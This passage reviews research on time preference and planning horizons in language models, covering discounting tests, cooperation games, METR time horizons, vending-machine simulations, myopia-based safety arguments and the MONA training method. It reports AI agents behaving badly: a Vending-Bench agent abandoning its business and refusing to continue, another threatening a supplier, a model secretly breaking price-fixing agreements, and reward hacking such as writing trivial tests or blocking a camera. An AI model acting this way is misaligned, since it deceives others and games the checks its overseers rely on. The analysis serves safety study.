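An experimenter can rule out execution errors by asking a model to choose between two payments that require nothing further from it. Lookahead also matters little, because the question states both payments and their dates. If written reasoning changes the answer, it has probably changed the model's time preference, meaning how much it discounts later money. In games about sharing, a player also gives something up now and may gain from it later, but its choice depends on how much weight it gives to the other players' gains as well as on its time preference.

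### Measuring time preference

The usual test offers a smaller payment now or a larger one later. In the hyperbolic form, a payment r after a delay of d days has the present value

V = r / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose the choice is between $31 today and $85 in a week. The two are equally good if 85 / (1 + 7k) = 31, which gives a k of about 0.25, and anyone with a lower k should wait.

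One answer shows only whether k is above or below 0.25, so the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a standard psychology test, asks 27 such questions with different amounts and delays. The researcher then picks the k that fits the most answers. In the original study, k was about 0.013 for people who did not use drugs and about 0.025 for people dependent on heroin. With a k of 0.013, $31 today is worth as much as $33.82 in a week.

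Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They assigned each model a role, either an adult with a stable job or a person in treatment for heroin use. The models answered either with a single word or after reasoning for up to 200 tokens.

They also looked for the switch point in each question, which is the larger payment at which the model changed its answer. They held the smaller payment and the delay fixed and varied the larger payment up to 20 times the smaller one. In the last two columns, the first number is for direct answers and the second is for answers after written reasoning.

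| Model and role | k from the questionnaire (direct answers) | Switch points found, out of 27 | Median k at those points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, adult with a job | 0.0025 | 26, 10 | 0.018, 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24, 3 | 0.033, 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, adult with a job | 0.0016 | 8, 12 | 0.057, 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9, 13 | 0.002, 0.012 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that language models discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. Their estimate comes from the questionnaire, on which a Claude and a Gemini model also had a k of 0.0016. But the switch points for the adult with a job give median values of k that are all above the human 0.013, which suggests steeper discounting than in people. No people took the switch-point test, so the comparison is rough. Still, the same model can seem very patient or rather impatient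 depending on the method, and it is unclear whether it has a stable time preference.

### What brief reasoning changed

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more impatient. In the role of the adult with a job, it had a switch point in 26 of the 27 questions when it answered directly and in 10 when it reasoned first. In many of the other 17, it chose the immediate payment however large the later one became. For example, it preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7, more than 200 times the human figure.

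The model hardly compared the two payments in its reasoning. From question to question, it repeated nearly the same sentence, that money today gives immediate access and is useful for immediate needs. When the later payment was $85, it also mentioned inflation, which could not matter much over a week. Writing out its reasoning seems to have led it to a stock argument for taking the money now. It was not failing to look ahead, since the question stated both amounts and the delay.

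Sometimes the answer did not follow from the reasoning. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later payment was $925. Its written reasoning favoured the immediate payment both times. The grid-world agent, by contrast, relied heavily on its written reasoning.

Qwen3-8B became unusually patient when it reasoned in the role of the heroin user. It chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 original questions, often explaining that waiting would help its recovery, and it even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today. The real patients showed the opposite pattern, and the model's choices look more like part of a story about recovery than a valuation of money. In the role of the adult with a job, reasoning changed its median k only slightly.

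The number of switch points is also hard to interpret for Qwen3-8B. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switch point as a sign of extreme impatience. But in the condition where Qwen3-8B chose the immediate payment only five times, it had no switch point in 14 questions, so in at least nine of those it had chosen to wait at the original amount.

These results are weak evidence about deliberation in general. They come from two small models role-playing a person, and the models were prompted to write a short explanation rather than the long reasoning trace a model produces in thinking mode.

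### Thinking mode and orderly discounting

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested thinking mode itself. They offered models pairs of payments with delays of up to 180 days and fitted the probability of choosing the later one as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p),

where d is the extra delay, p is the premium for waiting as a share of the smaller payment, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For an agent that discounts in an orderly way, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive. The premium at which it is indifferent, −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂, then rises with the delay.

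Most models, including several in thinking mode, did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, the opposite of what discounting would produce. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with thinking on or off, but its indifference curves differed between the two settings. Tak and colleagues conclude that deliberation changed the model's discounting schedule, but they don't say whether it became more or less patient.

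Thinking did make the models' choices more consistent in other ways. They were less likely to change their answer when the options came in a different order, and Qwen3-4B almost always chose a gamble over a sure payment when the gamble's average payoff was higher. Careless answers alone therefore do not explain the disorderly discounting. Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce other biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found this by testing six biases, including anchoring and loss aversion but not present bias, at increasing amounts of reasoning.

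### Choices with a deadline

Choosing the later reward can also be a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated the time horizon for judging the benefit. If that horizon is one, two or five years, the $20,000 is the right choice because the larger sum arrives too late. The table shows how often four of the models chose the larger sum.

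| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None stated | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version without a thinking mode, mostly picked whichever option came first, which made it look undecided. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, its answer changed in at least 94% of cases.

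Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models choose the smaller sum for any horizon under ten years without reasoning about delivery dates. However, a model that reasoned correctly would make the same choices, because the larger sum arrives at ten years. Better evidence for a shortcut is that some smaller Claude models chose according to the order of the options when the horizon was 20 or 50 years.

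On the prompts without a deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum 99% of the time with thinking off and 97% with it on. Reasoning could have made the model much more impatient here, but it did not. Yet elsewhere, after a few sentences of reasoning, the same model refused $620 in a week. The difference may be that neither sum in this test was available immediately, so the usual argument for taking money today did not apply.

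### Newer models and instructions about time

Some of this instability may be a weakness of small or older models. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured patience in models released between May 2024 and November 2025. It separately scored each model's patience, the consistency of its choices, and its ability to solve a similar problem with a single clear goal. Newer models were generally more consistent and more competent, and varying the prompt across 36 wordings had little effect on the patience score. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues that suggests language models may discount hyperbolically.

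However, newer models are still inconsistent in some tests. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time when it was the second option and 17% when it was the first. A test that always used the same order could have made the model seem very patient or very impatient.

A model's time preference may also depend on what the user asks for. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They calculated a discount factor from each model's choices, with possible values from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, shifted across nearly the whole range. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

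The two reasoning models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. Reasoning seems to help these models apply the time preference that a situation calls for. But the comparison is between different models, so something else about their training may explain the difference. Mazyaki and colleagues did include a prompt to think step by step, but it told the models not to show the steps and to return only a number. A model without a separate reasoning trace therefore had nowhere to write its reasoning.

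### Steering time preference in the hidden states

Researchers can also try to change a model's time preference without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took 300 pairs of long-term and immediate choices and calculated the average difference between the hidden states these choices produced in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They then multiplied this difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's hidden states while it processed new questions.

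The researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to the text of the long-term option than to that of the immediate one. At the best setting, the average difference in log probability per token rose from 0.17 to 1.39, which they describe as multiplying the relative odds of the long-term option by about 3.4. Pushing the model in the opposite direction favoured the immediate option. In open-ended answers, the model wrote more about strategy when pushed toward the long term and more about urgent problems when pushed the other way.

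Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The main measurement used only 20 questions and compared texts the researchers had supplied, not choices the model made. Slightly stronger steering degraded the model's writing. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although a probe best distinguished long-term from immediate choices at layer 26. Because this model has no thinking mode, the experiment does not show whether a long reasoning trace would preserve the effect of steering or undo it.

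### Keeping or sharing in a single round

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four, in which each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all. The game doubles every contribution and splits it equally, so contributing 100 points gives 50 to each player, including the contributor.

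A contributor therefore loses 50 points, while each of the other three gains 50. Each player ends up with 200 points if everybody contributes and 100 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a player ends up with 50 more points if it keeps its own.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered in a single step. With five or six written reasoning steps, its contribution rate dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and answer again also reduced contributions by 58%. Li and Shirado then compared models that reason before answering with related models that do not:

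| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

The Claude comparison is the best controlled in the table because it changes only the setting, and it shows the smallest relative drop. But the first experiment also used a single model, GPT-4o, whose behaviour changed a great deal. Reasoning can clearly reduce contributions, but the size of the reduction depends on the model.

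This change is not a shift toward short-sightedness, because keeping the points in a single round has no later consequences for the player to overlook. A selfish player should keep them whatever its lookahead depth or discount factor, while a player that values the others' gains as much as its own should contribute.

Reasoning may therefore have changed the model's goal rather than its horizon. The prompt did not tell the model to maximise its own points, but the last step in one of the five-step traces was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Tak and colleagues found something similar for gambles, where thinking models maximised expected money without being asked to. However, Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain, so a model could reasonably have allowed for later rounds.

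### When the same players meet again

Repeated rounds give a selfish player a possible reason to contribute. Suppose the other three contribute until somebody keeps their points, and after that nobody contributes again. A player who always contributes gets 200 points every round. A player who keeps its points gets 250 once and then 100 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, contributing is better if

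200 / (1 − γ) > 250 + 100γ / (1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 1/3. A player that counts only the present round would keep its points and lose much more later. In this situation, refusing to contribute really is short-sighted.

But this depends on how the others react. If they ignore what the player does, keeping the points is better in every round, however far ahead the player looks. Looking further ahead can even discourage contributing. If everybody knows which round is the last, a selfish player has no reason to contribute in it. That player can then work out that the others will not reciprocate a contribution made in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

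Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds without telling them in advance that the game would repeat or how long it would last. After each round, the models learned the result and that they would play again with the same group. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. These figures match a group's total gain over what it would have had if everyone had kept their points. The maximum possible gain was 4,000.

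In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, so o1 received less later because it had kept its points. It is not clear that any single o1 model lost more this way than it gained immediately. A model that contributes when the others seldom do may lose points.

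An experimenter could settle this by putting one model in a group with three programmed players who stop contributing as soon as the model does. The prompt would state how they behave and the probability of another round, which serves as γ. A selfish model that looks ahead should start to contribute when this probability rises above 1/3, while one that considers only the current round should never contribute. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would show whether deliberation makes it more responsive to the future.

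### Games with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let the players influence one another more directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then pay one token to add one token to another member's total or remove three from it.

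Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The first three models have no built-in reasoning.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
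| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Contributions by o1-mini fell over the rounds until they collapsed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons that agents gave for their decisions. Agents in groups that became more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely to write about the common good than agents in collapsing groups, and 38 points more likely to write about influencing the course of the game. Agents in collapsing groups wrote more about free-riding and the best strategy for a selfish player.

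Llama-3.3-70B looked beyond its immediate return from the pool, reasoning that a high contribution might influence how others rewarded or punished it. In the group without punishments, o1-mini also considered how the others would behave, but it reasoned that they were unlikely to contribute more and that keeping everything would maximise its own payoff. Because all seven agents were copies of the same model, expecting the others not to contribute more helped to bring that outcome about.

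Every agent in the experiment had to give reasons for its decisions, so the experiment cannot show the effect of writing out reasons. It compares models with and without training to reason at length, and the results are mixed. GPT-4o-mini contributed much more than o1-preview but earned less. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, but payoffs fell and free-riding was most common at high effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

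## Agents observed over long runs

The payment questions and sharing games end after one choice or a few rounds. Agents now work for hours or days, long enough for an early mistake to affect hundreds of later decisions. Records of long runs show how agents cope with this but seldom why, because the agents being compared usually differ in much more than whether they reason in writing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

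METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by how long people take on tasks that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 170 tasks, mostly about software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, while one of the longer ones, speeding up a trading program with custom code for a graphics processor, takes eight hours.

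Experts attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model tried each task about eight times. They then fitted the curve

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again gives a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours might therefore have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and the same curve would give it a 20% chance at a ten-hour task.

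The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the test to 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
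| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five estimates are from January 2026. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the fitting method that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

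In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

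### Whether reasoning models changed the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. The reasoning model o3 was above this trend (p = 0.006). On METR's expanded set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so growth sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

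In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons of individual models could change by a factor of two.

Part of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models passed through this easier range just as reasoning models were appearing. But this can't explain the later growth from two hours for o3 to a working week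 for Astra.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw somewhat faster progress in 2025 but no very large jumps, despite big increases in reinforcement learning. That training is the main reason the trend is weak evidence about deliberation. Developers gave reasoning models much more practice at coding and other tasks with checkable answers, which could have lengthened their horizons even if deliberating before each action contributed little.

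The way runs fail is more informative. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, the reasoning model that followed o1-preview, and classified the causes:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
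| Other | 1 | 1 |

The clearest difference is that o1 rarely repeated failed actions. This fits the running-sum experiment, where Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not misled by their own earlier mistakes. Despite the counts, o1 may still have planned better than GPT-4, because it succeeded at more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. But the counts provide no evidence that deeper lookahead produced the improvement.

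### Why a long time horizon does not show deep lookahead

METR warns against reading the horizon as the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

Long tasks don't necessarily reward foresight either. METR's example of a typical one is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs a good record of the past to do this, but it can make a lot of progress by fixing whichever error appears next. METR does exclude work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Later steps therefore depend on earlier ones, but the agent doesn't necessarily have to anticipate them.

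The horizon combines how reliable a model is with which tasks it can do at all, so it is not a pure measure of execution length either. If agents failed only through independent slips at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, by the formula for execution length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the measured ratio at about a quarter, and Kwa and colleagues' range is lower still. A constant slip rate would also give a model similar odds on all tasks of the same length. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

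Deliberation may not account for the whole difference between Astra's horizon of a working week and its horizon without written reasoning, which was probably under an hour. The shorter figure comes from short-answer problems, whereas an agent working on software can also run its code and read the error messages.

Lookahead probably matters more where results arrive late and nobody can check them automatically, as in choosing a research direction. Models do worse on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close to METR's standard, which no model had approached a year earlier. Poor judgement about what makes a good test could explain the weak designs as easily as a short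 planning horizon.

Agents' time horizons may be much shorter in the workplace than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons based on METR's trend are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its employees' work, and 41 times those in Google's. But he extrapolated his METR-based figures from another capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

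### Running a vending machine for months

A run can also be very long without containing any difficult decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. One of its examples of a long run with simple decisions is Vending-Bench, a simulated business that has become a standard test of whether agents keep working toward their goal.

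In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent searched for suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices and told a second agent when to stock the machine. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

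Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that failed.

Many of these runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods could arrive later in the day. The second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

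In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, then refused to continue for hundreds of messages while it still had almost all of its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already arrived. An o3-mini agent stopped making tool calls and instead described them in prose for about 1,300 messages.

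The failing agents had a false belief about the present and based later decisions on it, so it would be misleading to call this short lookahead. Buying stock means paying now for sales days later, and in its best run Sonnet considered average daily sales and weekend peaks when it ordered. Like the grid-world model that settled on a move early in its trace, the failing agents held to a conclusion, but they did so while new evidence kept arriving. Self-conditioning could be part of the cause, since each angry email became context for the next, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this by editing the history.

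The study also tested whether the growing length of the text caused the failures. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the day memory filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167). This is evidence against length as the whole explanation. Forgetting could still have contributed, because seven of the nine models stopped selling only after their memory was full and older messages were dropping out. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

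Some agents became less active instead of collapsing. All the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and o3-mini spent long periods waiting for the next day without ordering or restocking.

Comparing Sonnet with o3-mini reveals little about deliberation. Sonnet, which has no built-in reasoning, earned far more on average than the reasoning model o3-mini, but o3-mini made money in four of its five runs and Sonnet in three. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries that it never looked up again, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it as a chain of thought does. They did not run the same model with and without reasoning. Researchers could do so in the same business, offering the agent cheaper goods with longer delivery times to see whether reasoning makes it more willing to wait.

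### What newer models do with the business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In another version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. The best models of 2026 can therefore keep a simulated business running for a year, although the rules have changed too much to compare this balance directly with the 2025 result of $2,218.

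Opus 5 earned some of that money by deceiving its competitors. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 agreed to fix prices, secretly charged less, and broke 11 agreements in all. Undercutting a deal this way is profitable only if the competitors keep their prices high afterwards, so it looks more like planning than anything in the 2025 failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already proposed a minimum price and undercut it, and Opus 5 may have copied the tactic. We can't tell from the final balances how far ahead either model looked.

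Real customers have been harder for agents to handle. Futurism describes an agent that ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Giving customers what they ask for at the business's expense could come from short-sightedness, but it could equally come from training that rewards a model for being helpful.

### Differences other than reasoning

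These records compare whole agents. A reasoning model may also have been trained differently, and a new agent may have better tools for keeping notes. The scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, often changes too. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual one for o1 and o1-preview.

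METR ran five models under two scaffolds to measure how much the choice of scaffold matters. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the older scaffold, which gave o3 a time horizon of 94 minutes, compared with 78 under the newer one. On the expanded set of tasks, o3's horizons were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. Differences of this size can't explain the growth in horizons from minutes to days, but they could hide a modest effect of written reasoning or be mistaken for one.

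Business records are harder still to interpret. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents operate vending machines at several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, let an agent run a real shop. The shop lost money at first because of mistakes and exploitable discounts, then did better in a second phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

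## What the evidence means for safety arguments that rely on myopia

Some safety researchers have hoped to use a short planning horizon as a safeguard, even though it makes an agent worse at long tasks. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because this will later let it pursue other goals. An agent that did not care about the future would have no reason to deceive its trainers in this way. Whether the experiments on written reasoning support this hope depends on which kind of short horizon they found.

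### The argument and its first premise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that gives no weight to later steps has no reason to deceive anyone now in order to gain later.
2. Some methods of training produce such agents.
3. Developers can therefore use these agents safely, even if they are very capable.

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several exceptions to the first premise, which looks true by definition. Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent that can press a button to gain a reward of 1 in this episode and lose 10 in the next. Refusing to press resembles deception, because the agent gives up reward now to have more later. If the agent multiplies the next episode's reward by a discount factor γ, it refuses whenever γ is above 0.1. The test requires the agent to press, so even a very impatient agent would fail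 it.

The button can also be used to detect non-myopia. Normally, nothing an agent does in one training episode affects its reward in another, so an agent that cares about later episodes can behave just like one that doesn't. When an action does affect reward in the next episode, the two behave differently.

An agent with γ = 0 may still refuse to press if it reasons that the agent in the previous episode thought as it does and so made the same choice. If it presses, it gains 1 but expects to lose 10 because its predecessor also pressed, for a total of −9. If it refuses, it expects 0, so refusing is better even within the present episode.

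Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose every agent after the thousandth step receives the penalty of 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at should refuse to press the button if it sees more than a 10% chance that it is past that point. Xu and Hubinger suggest that an AI system might behave deceptively for a related reason if it can't tell training from deployment. An agent that cares only about the present could also refuse because its goal is "do not press the button", though they doubt that training would produce the equivalent of this in practice.

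Training may remove the first exception. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, points out that an agent that cooperated across episodes would give up some reward in the current one, so reinforcement learning would train away this habit. A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post agrees, but expects little or no training pressure against the reasoning based on uncertainty. The commenter also doubts that a myopic agent would stay myopic, because long-term values seem likely to prevail once it reasons at length.

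The first premise also does not cover deception that is rewarded immediately. A perfectly myopic agent may lie whenever a lie brings reward in the present step.

### Whether a myopic agent can do long-range work

A safe agent is of little use if it can't do anything valuable. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2021) defended the idea of a capable agent whose goal concerns only its next action. For example, its goal might be to produce the action that a trustworthy person would choose after consulting a huge number of copies of themselves. The agent might have to reason about consequences years away to work out what that person would do, but its goal would be only to match the person's action, not to bring about those consequences.

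Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that useful long-range work reintroduces the danger. If an AI system designs tiny machines that have to coordinate for days, he argued, something in the system has reasoned that far ahead, whatever its parts look like. Another participant, dxu, trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view, said that a model imitating a far-sighted process either fails to copy the planning that makes the process useful or copies it well enough to copy any deception too.

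Hubinger accepted that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and replied that developers should choose a process that would not deceive. They would train a model to imitate this process because running it directly would take far too much computation. Yudkowsky answered that real imitations would be imperfect and would become deadly when scaled up. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like a trustworthy person is unsafe, because it may have learned a different goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. His proposal works only if developers know that the model's goal is imitation.

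Hubinger and Yudkowsky disagree partly because Hubinger calls an agent myopic if its goal doesn't extend beyond its own action, however far ahead it reasons, while Yudkowsky thinks far-sighted reasoning is dangerous by itself. Forecasting is a modest example in Hubinger's favour. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests chaining short-term forecasts to predict a distant outcome. An agent could predict next month's forecast of an event ten years away and be scored next month, so it would need to care about only one month. But a forecast is a much more limited product than a working machine, so this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection in general.

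Under Hubinger's definition, we cannot determine whether an agent is myopic by measuring how far ahead it looks. Finding that it looks two moves ahead, or twenty, would therefore neither support nor refute his proposal.

### The dispute over next-token prediction

Language models once seemed likely to satisfy the second premise because they learn by predicting one token at a time. Wu and colleagues did not call ordinary training "myopic", because ordinary training also rewards pre-caching. But safety depends more on whether a model would write a less likely token now to make later text easier to predict. Pretraining does not reward this, because the training text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts.

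*Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022) proposed testing whether models steer their text this way anyway. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) asked models whether they would give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Some models answered yes, which Hubinger saw as early evidence of non-myopia. However, the answers show a stated time preference, not how a model chooses its tokens, and later experiments found that such preferences can depend on the order of the options.

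Reinforcement learning has since made much of this dispute outdated. During this training, a model continues from its own output, so it can influence what comes later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that developers normally give one reward at the end of an episode. Training then strengthens each action according to the final result, which is the opposite of training a model to be myopic.

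### How MONA trains one step at a time

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, tries to make training myopic without making the agent useless. In state s, it trains the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must not base the approval on what happens after the action.

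MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that increases its reward only at a later step, though it may still gain by misleading its overseer about the present action.

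They compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. The third was a small grid world with longer episodes.

| Task | Possible trick | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, but poor programs | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
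| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in a second box | The agent blocked the camera | The agent pushed in one box |

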